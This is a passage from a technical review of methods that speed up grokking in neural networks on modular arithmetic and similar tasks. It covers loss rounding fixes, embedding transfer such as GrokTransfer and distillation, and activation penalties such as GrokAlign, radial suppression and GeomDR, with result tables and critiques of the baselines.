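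With StableMax and no weight decay, the networks with two hidden layers grokked when trained on 40% of the addition table. With ordinary softmax, their test accuracy had stayed at chance. Their weight norm increased substantially as they generalized, which is further evidence that a falling norm isn't necessary for grokking. StableMax doesn't remove the delay, however, because the network can still lower its loss by scaling up its outputs.

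Barron and colleagues showed that the rounding error can be fixed without changing the loss. One only has to avoid adding the small number to 1 before taking the logarithm:

$$L = \operatorname{log1p}\Bigl(\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j - z_y}\Bigr)$$

The standard function log1p computes $\ln(1+x)$ accurately for tiny $x$. With it, the gradient for the correct class equals minus the sum of the other classes' gradients, as it should, and no longer rounds to zero at a margin of 16.6. The full code also handles very large positive differences, which would make the exponential overflow.

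The exact version gives a cleaner test of how much rounding errors matter. Barron and colleagues first trained a transformer on addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1 and 32-bit numbers. The mean final test accuracy was 94.3% with the standard loss, 97.3% with StableMax and 100% with the corrected loss. The standard loss also reached 100% with 64-bit numbers, so rounding errors explain the shortfall. The shortfall is small, so weight decay already prevents most of the damage from rounding errors.

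Without weight decay, the damage was much greater. On the task $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97, a network with the standard loss reached 61% test accuracy, then fell to 23% when its margin hit the rounding threshold around step 1,250. With the corrected loss, test accuracy rose smoothly to 85%.

Such sudden drops come from an interaction between rounding and Adam. While the computed gradients are almost zero, Adam's running average of their squares decays. When an example falls back below the threshold, its gradient reappears, and Adam divides it by a very small number and takes a huge step. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) also traces these spikes to rounding in the loss, and reports that they vanish when only the logits and the loss are computed with 64-bit numbers.

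Barron and colleagues show that with weight decay, the margin stops growing at about $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the constant in Adam's denominator. For the default of $10^{-8}$, this limit is 18.4, just above the threshold of 16.6, so the network repeatedly reaches the threshold. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-7}$ lowers the limit to 16.1 and avoids the spikes. Raising it much further is risky, because Prieto and colleagues found that a large $\epsilon$ can itself stop learning.

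Some of the collapses that Wang observed could have the same cause, since a network that has generalized on modular addition easily reaches such margins. If so, the sustained grokking step partly measures a numerical fault, and correcting the loss might narrow the gap between Muon and AdamW. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with a corrected loss, though it would take little compute. It makes sense to correct the loss before comparing any optimizers for stability.

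Outside the usual grokking tasks, there is less to gain. Prieto and colleagues tried both of their methods on image classification and on language modelling:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText-103 (correct word piece among top five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 87.2% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| StableMax | 87.0% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 51.9% |
| ⊥Grad | 87.2% | 62.7% | 69.0% | 59.6% |

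⊥Grad helped on CIFAR-100 and made little difference elsewhere. StableMax did clearly worse on the two largest datasets. Networks in ordinary training rarely become so confident that rounding stops them from learning, so the exact correction is the safer choice there. It leaves the loss unchanged and adds almost no overhead.

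## Transferring embeddings from a smaller or already trained network

Some methods replace part of a network's random starting weights with weights that another network has learned. In the best-known version, GrokTransfer, a large network starts with the embedding learned by a very small one. The large network then generalizes almost without delay, and training both networks took about a fifth as long as training the large one from scratch. However, the small network has to get through its own delay first. Weights from a network that grokked a different task can also help if the tasks are closely related, but otherwise they can prevent grokking.

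### How the embedding affects the delay

In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared four fixed embeddings on addition modulo 113. They trained a three-layer network on 25% of the addition table and tuned the starting scale, learning rate and weight decay separately for each embedding. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who wrote the ridge regression proof.)

| Embedding | Vector for the number $a$ | Result |
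|---|---|---|
| One-hot | A 1 in position $a$ and zeros elsewhere | Delay, then a sharp jump |
| Text | 128 numbers from a general OpenAI text-embedding model | Delay, then a sharp jump |
| Binary | The seven binary digits of $a$ | Gradual generalization |
| Fourier | $\cos(2\pi ka/113)$ and $\sin(2\pi ka/113)$ for seven frequencies $k$ | No delay |

The Fourier embedding contains the same kind of cosines and sines that Nanda and colleagues found in trained networks, so it gives the network a large part of the solution. Starting with this embedding removes the delay, so a network that starts without one probably spends most of the delay finding it. Xu and colleagues also doubt that lazy training is the only cause of the delay, because the delay with one-hot vectors persisted despite careful tuning of the starting scale.

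Binary embeddings help with addition but don't remove the jump on modular multiplication. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in a network that received the numbers directly, without an embedding. Training and test accuracy rose together on addition, but the network failed to generalize on multiplication. With a learned embedding, it generalized on both tasks after a delay.

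The reason is that multiplication modulo a prime is addition in disguise. Modulo 7, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 3:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 6. For instance, 2 and 6 have the exponents 2 and 3, which add up to 5. This is the exponent of the number 5, which equals 2 × 6 = 12 modulo 7. Binary digits reflect the usual order of the numbers, but multiplication depends on the order of the exponents, in which the numbers look scrambled. A learned embedding can arrange the symbols in either order, which makes the two tasks almost equally hard.

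AlquBoj and colleagues offer two reasons why networks learn embeddings slowly. A symbol's embedding gets a gradient only when the symbol appears in the batch, but weight decay shrinks it at every step. The first layer also multiplies the embedding by its own weights, so each depends on the other for a useful gradient. They recommend a higher learning rate for the embedding than for the other weights. This is easier to try than transfer because it doesn't require a second network.

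### The GrokTransfer procedure

A good embedding is hard to design by hand for an unfamiliar task, so GrokTransfer gets one from the training data:

1. Train a small network on the task until its accuracy on validation data is clearly above chance.
2. Take its embedding matrix $A$, which has one short row per symbol. Set the large network's embedding to $E = A\cdot B$, where $B$ is a random matrix that turns each short row into a long one.
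3. Train the large network as usual, including both $A$ and $B$.

In one experiment on addition modulo 113, the small network had 4 numbers per symbol and hidden layers of width 16, compared with 128 numbers and a width of 512 in the large network. $A$ is a 113 × 4 matrix and $B$ is a 4 × 128 matrix, so together they have 964 adjustable numbers, compared with 14,464 in an ordinary embedding of the same size. Throughout training, the embeddings of all 113 symbols stay in a four-dimensional subspace, which has enough dimensions to hold the cosines and sines of two frequencies.

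The small network trains on the same data as the large one but can have a different architecture. GrokTransfer takes less compute than methods that extract a sparse mask from a grokked network, because those methods first require training the full-size network until it generalizes.

### A worked example with three neurons

Xu and colleagues prove that transfer removes the delay in a simpler problem. Each input is a list of $p$ numbers. The first two, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each $1$ or $-1$, and the label is their product. This is the XOR problem, since the label depends on whether the two signs agree. The other $p-2$ numbers are noise, each either $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$.

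The experiment used 400 training examples with $p = 80{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Each noise entry is small, but together the entries form a vector of length 14, ten times as long as the signal. A network with 2,048 hidden neurons fitted the training data by epoch 5 and began to generalize only around epoch 80.

The small network has just three neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{3} a_j\,\max(0,\; w_j\cdot x)$$

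The three-neuron network can't classify more than 75% of new inputs correctly. The inputs $x$ and $-x$ always have the same label, but no neuron is active on both. Classifying a positive pair correctly therefore takes two neurons with positive $a_j$, one for each input, and a negative pair takes two with negative $a_j$. The network has too few neurons for both pairs, so it must get at least one of these four inputs wrong.

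The trained network did reach about 75%, and its weights pointed in three of the four useful directions, such as $(-1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, with little weight on the noise. If we use these weights as an embedding, each input becomes three numbers. Without the noise, they are:

| $(x_1, x_2)$ | Label | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $1$ | $(0, 0, -2)$ |
| $(-1,-1)$ | $1$ | $(0, 0, 2)$ |
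| $(-1,1)$ | $-1$ | $(2, -2, 0)$ |
| $(1,-1)$ | $-1$ | $(-2, 2, 0)$ |

All four cases are now clearly separate, even though the small network could not classify them all. Its neurons replace negative values with zero, so it loses the difference between $-2$ and $0$. The large network receives the values before this step.

### The one-step theorem

The large network in the theorem has $m$ neurons on top of the copied weights $U$:

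$$f_L(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\max(0,\; v_j\cdot U^\top x)$$

Each $a_j$ is randomly set to $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$, and each of the three entries of $v_j$ starts at $v_\text{init}$ or $-v_\text{init}$. Training updates only the $v_j$, using gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ on the exponential loss $e^{-yf_L(x)}$.

The theorem assumes that the copied weights contain three of the four useful directions, plus some leftover weight $\delta$ on the noise inputs. It also requires a large number of examples $n$ and, for some constant $C > 1$:

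- weak noise, $\varepsilon \le \left(n/(p\log^3 n)\right)^{1/4}$
- little leftover weight on the noise, $\|\delta\|_F \le C\varepsilon\sqrt{p/n}$
- small starting weights, $v_\text{init} \le C\log^{-3/2} n$
- a step size in proportion to them, $\sqrt m\,v_\text{init}/C \le \alpha \le \sqrt m\,v_\text{init}$
- enough neurons, $m \ge 2\log^3 n$.

Then, with probability at least $1 - O(1/n^2)$, the network classifies every training example correctly after a single gradient step, and its test error is at most $\exp(-\Omega(\log^2 n))$. The experiment above satisfies the noise condition, since that condition's bound is about 0.07 for 400 examples and 80,000 inputs.

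The proof covers only the large network and takes the small network's weights as given. The bound on $\delta$ comes from measurements on trained networks. In the experiment, the small network's accuracy jumped suddenly near epoch 100, later than the jump in the large network trained from scratch. Transfer therefore saves no epochs in this example, but it reduces computation because the slow part of training happens in a network with 3 neurons instead of 2,048.

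The small network can also be too small. With a single neuron, the embedding is one number per input, and each class includes both positive and negative values. Because the large network has no bias terms, its prediction depends only on the sign of that number, so it can't learn the task.

### Results on arithmetic and parity

GrokTransfer almost eliminated the delay in fully connected networks trained on modular addition and multiplication. It also worked on sparse parity with 40 bits, of which three determine the label. The small network itself showed a delay on this task, but the large one improved steadily.

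These comparisons have better baselines than most in this field, because Xu and colleagues also searched over starting scales, learning rates and weight decays for the networks trained from scratch. They picked the settings that reached 99% test accuracy soonest, which favoured high learning rates. The high learning rates made the accuracy of the large networks oscillate, so these networks may have first reached 99% much earlier than they began to stay there.

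An embedding from a small fully connected network also helped a transformer with eight layers. Xu and colleagues copied it when the small network first reached 30% test accuracy on addition. The times were:

| Training run | Time |
|---|---|
| Small network | 2.8 seconds |
| Transformer with the copied embedding | 71.1 seconds |
| Transformer from scratch | 392.7 seconds |

Including the small network, the speed-up in running time is 5.3 over a tuned baseline.

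They also compared GrokTransfer with Grokfast on a two-layer transformer. The delay between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy was 46 epochs with GrokTransfer and 1,119 with Grokfast. This comparison exaggerates GrokTransfer's advantage because the 46 epochs don't include training the small network. Both numbers are also delays, not the number of steps needed to grok, so they don't give a speed-up.

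### Has the delay gone, or moved?

Xu and colleagues tested how much training the small network needs before its embedding is useful. They copied its embedding at eight points between epochs 100 and 2,000, and trained a large network for 10,000 epochs with each copy. The large network's test accuracy rose with the small network's accuracy at the time of copying. They conclude that the small network must have grokked before the large one can generalize almost perfectly with little delay. The small network doesn't have to generalize perfectly, as the transformer's 30% embedding shows.

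By the paper's rough estimates, the eight-layer transformer takes about 10,000 epochs to generalize when trained from scratch. With transferred embeddings it takes about 1,000, after the small network has taken about 2,000 to generalize. The total falls to about 3,000 epochs, and two thirds of those are in the small network, which needs about ten thousand times less computation per example than the transformer.

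The saving depends on finding a small network that can start to generalize from the same data, which can take some searching. For parity, a two-layer network without bias terms did not generalize, so Xu and colleagues used three layers. The procedure also doesn't make the delay more predictable, since someone still has to watch the small network's validation accuracy and wait for it to rise. If the smallest network that can learn the task is almost as large as the target, the procedure saves little.

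*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a network learns reusable features during the delay. The task was one step of the Collatz map, which halves even numbers and turns an odd number $n$ into $3n+1$. A transformer's encoder received the digits of a number in base 8, and its decoder produced the digits of the result. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze the encoder of a network trained for 500,000 steps on 1,000 numbers, then trained a new decoder on 1,000 numbers. The new decoder reached 95% accuracy within 2,000 steps. With a frozen random encoder, accuracy was 27% after 18,000 steps, and a whole network trained from scratch reached 37%.

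The original network generalized near step 44,000. New decoders trained for 1,000 steps on encoders from different points in its training reached these accuracies:

| Encoder from step | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New decoder's accuracy | 30% | 33% | 60% | 82% | 93% | 94% |

The encoder was of little use early in the delay and kept improving long after the network had generalized. This part of the experiment used one seed, but it suggests that waiting a little longer before copying the encoder can help, at least when training the donor takes little compute.

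With 50,000 training numbers, the advantage disappeared. The network trained from scratch reached 99% accuracy after 1,500 steps, while the decoder on the trained encoder took 5,000 to 6,000. That encoder had trained on shorter numbers, which may have put it at a disadvantage. But the frozen random encoder needed only 2,750 steps, so learned features mainly help when data are scarce.

### Using a network that grokked another task

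Copying from a network already trained on a related task avoids having to train a small network first. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, using one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. They copied either the embedding or the middle layers from a network that had grokked one operation, froze the copied part, and trained the rest on another operation.

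Embeddings from addition sped up grokking on subtraction, and vice versa. Embeddings from either task did not work for multiplication, nor did multiplication embeddings work for addition or subtraction. In some of these cases, the network failed to grok even when trained on 90% of the table. Transferring the middle layers, however, sped up grokking in both directions between addition and multiplication.

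This fits the equivalence between the two operations. The middle layers can do the same calculation for both once an embedding has put the symbols in the right order, but each operation needs a different order. All three operations grokked with frozen random embeddings, so an unsuitable learned embedding can be worse than a random one. This is probably because an addition embedding stores mostly a few frequencies, which gives the later layers little other information.

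For more complicated expressions, Furuta and colleagues report the smallest share of the table that was enough for a network to grok within 300,000 steps. The usual share was 30%, and "never" means that no share they tried was enough.

| Task | From scratch | Addition embedding | Addition middle layers | Multiplication embedding | Multiplication middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2a+b$ | 50% | 30% | 30% | Never | 30% |
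| $ab+b$ | 50% | Never | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| $a^2-b^2$ | 30% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| $(a+b)^3$ | 30% | 30% | Never | Never | Never |
| $a^3+ab$ | 90% | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Transfer reduced the data required for $2a+b$ and for $ab+b$, which is the product $(a+1)b$. It never helped on the quadratic and cubic expressions tested, and usually hurt.

Similarity between tasks doesn't fully predict whether transfer works. The middle layers of a subtraction network failed even when the new network was also learning subtraction. Freezing probably makes this worse, because the new embedding then has to match the exact encoding that the old layers were trained on. A simpler use of frozen features was more successful in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), where linear classifiers learned subtraction better from the features of networks that had grokked addition than from those of networks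 that had not.

### Which parts to copy

Jia (2026), in *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, tested copying every combination of parts and let the copied weights keep training. A one-layer transformer first learned $a+b$ modulo 113, and a new one then learned $2a+b$ from 20% of the possible input pairs. The table shows how many steps the new network took to reach 90% validation accuracy, over 12 seeds. Runs that never reached it count as 30,000 steps.

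| Copied parts | Successful runs | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 12 | 27,950 |
| Middle layers | 0 of 12 | 30,000 |
| Embedding | 12 of 12 | 4,221 |
| Output layer | 12 of 12 | 2,596 |
| Embedding and output layer | 12 of 12 | 1,675 |
| Embedding and middle layers | 12 of 12 | 1,354 |
| Output and middle layers | 12 of 12 | 1,158 |
| All | 12 of 12 | 1,058 |

Copying only the output layer gave a better starting point than copying only the embedding. In a two-layer network, however, the embedding was nearly essential. With all parts copied, the network reached 95% after 158 steps on average, but without the embedding only 2 of 12 runs reached it within 10,000 steps.

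The scale of the copied weights also matters. Jia rescaled each copied matrix to the norm of the random matrix it replaced:

$$W = W_\text{donor}\,\frac{\|W_\text{random}\|_F}{\|W_\text{donor}\|_F}$$

Without this, a network with only the embedding copied took 18,033 training steps instead of 4,221. Anyone who copies weights should therefore rescale them or tune their scale.

The original addition network took 5,738 steps to train. With the 1,058 steps after transfer, the total is 6,796, about a quarter of the average from scratch. Much of this saving comes from the choice of tasks, since plain addition is far easier to grok from scratch than $2a+b$.

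Jia also had the network read the numbers from images of handwritten digits. After learning the sum of two digits modulo 10, it learned their difference in 158 steps, compared with 1,421 from scratch. But learning the sum had taken 4,933 steps, so transfer saves steps here only if the first network already exists or serves several new tasks. Evidence from outside arithmetic is scarce, and *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes the transfer of grokked transformers to new tasks as largely underexplored.

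On permutations of five objects, the result depended on the size and shape of the transformer. The donor had learned to compose two permutations $a$ and $b$, and the new task was to compute $aba^{-1}$. In a transformer with 427,000 parameters and two wide attention heads, copying all parts lowered the final accuracy from 99% to 66%. With four narrower heads and the same number of parameters, it raised the final accuracy from 43% to 80%. A transfer that helps in one architecture may therefore hurt in another, so it needs to be compared with a run from scratch.

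### Keeping the accuracy after transfer

Fast generalization after transfer doesn't always last. In Jia's experiments, networks with all parts copied reached 95% validation accuracy, then dropped by an average of 22 percentage points at some point in the next 1,500 steps. With two layers, the drop was 81 points. Some networks trained from scratch had similar drops, so transfer isn't their only cause.

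In one-layer networks, freezing the embedding and the output layer once the network had generalized almost eliminated the drop. In two-layer networks, the drop was still 65 points, and keeping it below one point required freezing the first of the two middle blocks as well.

Jia also kept three-layer networks stable without freezing anything, by lowering the learning rate as validation accuracy rose and keeping Adam's average of squared gradients from shrinking freely. The second change guards against huge steps like those Adam takes after rounding errors.

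### Learning from another network's outputs

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, transferred knowledge without copying weights. They used distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to match the output probabilities of a trained one (the teacher) as well as the correct answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_\text{answers} + \alpha\,L_\text{teacher}$$

The teacher had grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113, and the student had to learn the same operation modulo 107. With only 20% of the table, a student without a teacher didn't generalize within 30,000 steps. With the teacher, the student generalized quickly, even without weight decay and while its weight norm was rising.

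It is unclear what the student learned from the teacher. The two networks used different moduli, so the teacher's final answers would often be wrong for the student. Singh and colleagues therefore matched the outputs at the operator symbol, which comes before the modulus in the input, hoping to transfer something general about the operation. Matching another network's probabilities can also act as a regularizer. A teacher that had only memorized its training data would be a useful control, because any benefit from it couldn't come from a general method of addition.

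They also continued training the network that had grokked modulo 113, this time modulo 107. It learned the new task quickly but soon forgot the old one. Adding distillation preserved almost all of its accuracy on the old task, so distillation is useful when one network has to handle both.

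## Regularizing the network's internal representations

GrokTransfer gives a network useful features at the start. Other methods add a penalty to the training loss, so that the network forms such features sooner by itself:

$$L = L_\text{task} + \lambda(t)\,R$$

Here $R$ measures a property of the hidden activations or of the map from inputs to outputs, and $\lambda(t)$ is the strength of the penalty at step $t$. Most of these penalties can be used without knowledge of the task, but contrastive grouping requires knowing which examples belong together.

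| Method | What the penalty discourages | When it is active | Knowledge of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrokAlign | Outputs that change quickly with the input | From the start | None |
| Radial suppression | Activation vectors much longer or shorter than a set length | From the start | None |
| GeomDR | Variation outside a few main directions | After an initial phase without it | None |
| Unified Factored Organizers | Activations that a small second network can't reconstruct | Gradually, after a warm-up | None |
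| Contrastive grouping | Dissimilar activations for examples in the same group | Best in the first 2,000 epochs | Which examples belong together |

As with Grokfast, several of the largest speed-ups were measured against baselines with weak weight decay. Stronger decay, or holding the weight norm at a good value, can achieve much of the gain.

### GrokAlign

The Jacobian $J_x$ of a classifier is the matrix of output changes per input change. Its entry in row $c$ and column $i$ is the rate at which the score of class $c$ rises as the $i$-th input rises. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *GrokAlign*, penalize the size of this matrix at the training points. In its current form, the penalty is

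$$R = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|J_{x_i}\|_F^2$$

A ReLU network without bias terms is linear around almost every input, so $f(x) = J_x x$. Suppose $x = (1, 0)$ and one row of the Jacobian is $(2, 5)$. The score is $2\cdot1 + 5\cdot0 = 2$. The row $(2, 0)$ would give the same score, so the training loss provides no gradient for removing the 5. But at the nearby input $(1, 0.2)$, the first row gives a score of 3 and the second still gives 2. The squared lengths of the two rows are 29 and 4, so the penalty removes the 5. The leftover weights in ridge regression cause the same problem, except that here the irrelevant directions differ between examples.

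A network is *aligned* at $x$ if every row of its Jacobian is a multiple of $x$. Walker and colleagues prove that a network with the lowest training loss possible under a limit on its Jacobian's norm is aligned at all its training points.

### Why alignment should bring feature learning forward

The argument uses the sum of the Jacobian's rows, $\mu_x$. For a two-layer ReLU network under gradient descent,

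$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle x,\mu_x\rangle = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n m_i^\top\,\Theta(x,x_i)\,\mathbf 1$$

where $m_i$ is the remaining error on example $i$ and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x_i)$ measures how much a gradient step on example $i$ changes the outputs at $x$. Without bias terms, $\langle x,\mu_x\rangle$ is simply the sum of the class scores at $x$.

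In lazy training, $\Theta$ stays constant. If the errors $m_i$ have also stopped changing after memorization, the right-hand side is constant and $\langle x,\mu_x\rangle$ changes at a steady rate. A change in that rate then means that $\Theta$ is changing, which is feature learning. A change in $\langle x,\mu_x\rangle$ alone is not enough, because it also occurs under a constant kernel as long as some error remains. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* therefore requires a change in the rate, correcting the earlier 2025 paper, which treated any change in $\langle x,\mu_x\rangle$ as a sign of feature learning.

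Even the corrected theorem only provides a way to detect feature learning and doesn't prove that forcing a network into alignment causes it. A more direct explanation may be that large starting weights produce large outputs and a large Jacobian, which let the network fit its data with small relative changes to its weights. Reducing the Jacobian requires larger changes, so the features must change too. In an experiment on handwritten digits with enlarged starting weights, Walker and colleagues used the penalty to hold the average Jacobian norm near 5 instead of minimizing it, and the network didn't generalize.

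Alignment doesn't guarantee generalization either. The later paper constructs an aligned network with one hidden neuron per training example, active only for that example. This network is a lookup table, so alignment alone can't be the cause of grokking, as the 2025 paper claims.

### Results and limits of GrokAlign

Computing the full Jacobian would take a lot of computation, so one instead draws a random vector $u$ with one entry per class, computes $J_x^\top u$ with an extra backward pass, and uses the squared length of the result, which equals $\|J_x\|_F^2$ on average. A single random vector per example worked best. In the 2025 experiments, each step took almost 20% longer, judging by the reductions in steps and running time.

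These are the average numbers of epochs that fully connected networks needed to grok, over ten seeds, according to *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*:

| Task | Weight decay (both runs) | Baseline | GrokAlign | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with 40,000 inputs | 0.1 | 148 | 97 | 1.5 |
| Sparse parity, 40 bits | 0.1 | 2,000 | 101 | 19.8 |
| MNIST digits, cross-entropy | 0.01 | 2,070 | 329 | 6.3 |
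| MNIST digits, squared error | 0.01 | 7,630 | 1,170 | 6.5 |
| Addition modulo 61 | 1 | 265 | 166 | 1.6 |

The researchers searched for a good penalty strength but left the weight decay fixed, so the baselines were not tuned. This matters most on MNIST, where the starting weights were four times larger than usual. The baseline trained with cross-entropy took 2,070 epochs to grok, and in that time decay alone would have shrunk its weights by only about 15%. Stronger decay could have brought the weights back to their usual size much sooner.

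GrokAlign did not speed up grokking of modular addition in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues. Walker and colleagues suggest that the penalty favours a solution that treats the task as ordinary classification and conflicts with the Fourier solution. The network may also simply be reducing the penalty by making the embeddings longer and the later weights smaller, which is possible because in a transformer the penalty applies to the map from embeddings to outputs. When Walker and colleagues prevented this by freezing the embedding and output matrices, GrokAlign did speed up grokking.

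A penalty that is too strong pushes the Jacobian toward zero, which makes the network almost constant around each training point. A Jacobian norm near zero and falling accuracy together suggest this problem.

### Radial suppression

After memorization, a network can lower its loss by scaling up its outputs, which is the problem that ⊥Grad addresses in the weights. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, address it in the activations. They penalize each hidden activation vector $h$ for departing from a fixed length:

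$$R = \frac1d\left(\|h\|-\sqrt d\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in $h$, so a vector has the target length $\sqrt d$ when the average square of its entries is 1. For $d = 512$, the target is 22.6. A vector of length 25 adds 0.01 to the penalty, while one of length 100 adds 11.7.

The gradient of $R$ points along $h$, so it opposes growth in length without directly turning the vector. For long vectors, the penalty also resembles a selective weight decay. If $h = Wx$ and $\|h\|$ is much larger than $\sqrt d$, the average penalty is approximately

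$$\frac1d\operatorname{Tr}\left(W\,\Sigma_x W^\top\right)$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the inputs. Weights that act on strongly varying inputs shrink most, whereas ordinary weight decay shrinks all weights at the same rate.

Tiwari and colleagues apply the penalty from the first step. In fully connected networks, it acts on the hidden layers before the ReLU, and in transformers on the output of each attention and feed-forward block. They report these results:

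| Network and task | Without the penalty | With it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, addition modulo 97 | 15,540 epochs | 2,460 epochs | 6.3 |
| Two-layer transformer, addition modulo 97 | 8,000 epochs | 5,200 epochs | 1.5 |
| GPT-style transformer with 10 million parameters, three-digit addition | 22,500 steps | 9,800 steps | 2.3 |

On the largest model, the time per step rose from 0.32 to 0.35 seconds, so running time fell by a factor of about 2.1. The paper doesn't report when that model fitted its training data, so the gain may come from ordinary faster learning rather than a shorter delay between fitting and generalizing.

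For the two-layer network, the baseline used a weight decay of 0.1, which the paper calls strong. Truong and colleagues found that raising the decay from 0.1 to 1 made their transformer generalize six times sooner, about the same speedup as the penalty produced here. The comparison therefore lacks an obvious control, a baseline with a weight decay of 1.

The sixfold figure is also uncertain because the paper gives two grokking times for what appears to be the same penalized network. The comparison with weight decay lists 2,460 epochs, but a comparison with normalization layers lists 6,167, which would reduce the speed-up to a factor of 2.5. A sweep over three moduli and four training fractions supports the sixfold figure, since the penalty was four to seven times faster than a weight decay of 0.1 wherever both methods succeeded. When trained on only 30% of the modulo-97 table, the penalized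 network generalized after 26,980 epochs, while the baseline did not generalize within 50,000.

Layer normalization already controls the scale of activations and gives much of the same benefit. In the two-layer transformer, the grokking times were:

| Layer normalization | Penalty | Epochs to grok |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None within 100,000 |
| No | Yes | 14,500 |
| Yes, without a learned scale | No | 8,000 |
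| Yes, without a learned scale | Yes | 5,200 |
| Yes, with a learned scale | No | 7,500 |
| Yes, with a learned scale | Yes | 4,200 |

Adding layer normalization to a network that lacks it is therefore worth trying before the penalty.

The best penalty strength in the two-layer network was 0.05. The network still reached perfect test accuracy at strengths of 0.001 and 1, but took 8,200 and 9,900 epochs respectively. Too strong a penalty therefore slowed generalization but did not prevent it. On a small language model trained on Shakespeare, the penalty gave no speed-up and raised the validation loss slightly, from 1.585 to 1.608.

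### GeomDR: limiting the number of directions

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, penalizes how widely the activations spread. The activation vectors of all training examples in a layer have a covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues $\mu_1 \ge \dots \ge \mu_d$ are the variances along the main directions in which the activations vary. The *effective dimensionality* is

$$D_\text{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \mu_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \mu_j^2}$$

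If four directions each have a variance of 1, $D_\text{eff} = 4^2/4 = 4$. If their variances are 9, 1, 1 and 1, $D_\text{eff} = 12^2/84$, or about 1.7, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

Geometric Dimensionality Regularization, or GeomDR, penalizes the variance outside the leading $d^*$ directions, summed over the hidden layers:

$$R = \sum_{j=d^*+1}^{d}\mu_j$$

With variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 and $d^* = 2$, the penalty is 2. The penalty starts at a chosen step $t_s$ and rises smoothly to its full strength over $T$ steps:

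$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_\text{max}\,\frac{1-\cos\left(\pi(t-t_s)/T\right)}{2}$$

The main settings for modular addition were $d^* = 16$, $t_s = 2{,}000$, $T = 333$ and $\lambda_\text{max} = 1$.

Kazanskii trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers of width 128 on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. The mean grokking step fell from 362,100 to 6,900, a 52-fold speed-up. One of the five baseline runs never generalized and counts as 500,000 steps in the baseline mean.

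Raising the baseline's weight decay from 0.1 to 1, without GeomDR, reduced the mean to 27,200 steps, so GeomDR's speed-up over a tuned baseline is about fourfold. Even that speed-up is probably due to a single slow run. The five tuned runs had a standard deviation of 43,900 steps, which is possible with this mean only if one run took around 100,000 steps and the others averaged between 5,000 and 8,000. A typical run with tuned weight decay was therefore about as fast as one with GeomDR, whose advantage here is that all ten of its runs were fast.

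### When to start GeomDR and how much to compress

Kazanskii varied the starting step with ten seeds per setting. The table shows mean grokking steps, with failed runs counted as 500,000 steps:

| Starting step | Addition | Division | Permutations of five objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21,900 | 15,300 | 160,300 (1 failed) |
| 1,000 | 12,700 | 13,300 | 149,300 (2 failed) |
| 2,000 | 7,000 | 61,900 (1 failed) | 176,500 (2 failed) |
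| 4,000 | 8,100 | 66,400 (1 failed) | 163,300 (1 failed) |
| 8,000 | 21,400 | 62,800 (1 failed) | 162,100 |
| 16,000 | 25,500 | 24,500 | 273,600 (3 failed) |

On addition, the best time to start regularizing is between 2,000 and 4,000 steps. Kazanskii suggests that starting earlier disrupts useful features as they form, while starting later acts on a memorized solution that has become hard to change. The other tasks don't show the same window. On division, the high averages for starts between 2,000 and 8,000 steps come from single failed runs, and without those runs the averages are between 13,000 and 18,000 steps. The starting step therefore has to be tuned separately for each task.

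On addition, target dimensionalities of 16, 32 and 64 performed similarly, with means of 7,000 to 8,000 steps. Values of 8 or less raised the mean to between 15,000 and 18,000 steps, with large differences between seeds. On permutations, the strongest compression also led to more failures.

Strong compression did the most harm in transformers, though it helped at a width of 32, where GeomDR with $d^* = 4$ halved the number of steps to grokking on addition, from about 66,000 to 33,000. With the same $d^*$, only two of five runs generalized at a width of 64, and one of five at a width of 128. All the baseline runs at those widths generalized, in an average of 43,700 and 58,600 steps respectively. This may be because four directions can hold only two frequencies of the Fourier solution. Kazanskii concludes that wider transformers may need new settings.

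It is also unclear whether lower dimensionality causes the faster generalization. In the successful baseline runs, the effective dimensionality of the last hidden layer had halved after about 19,000 steps, but the network generalized 264,000 steps later, so low dimensionality alone was not enough. The penalty also falls if all activations shrink by the same factor, which leaves $D_\text{eff}$ unchanged. A penalty on the total variance would be a useful control.

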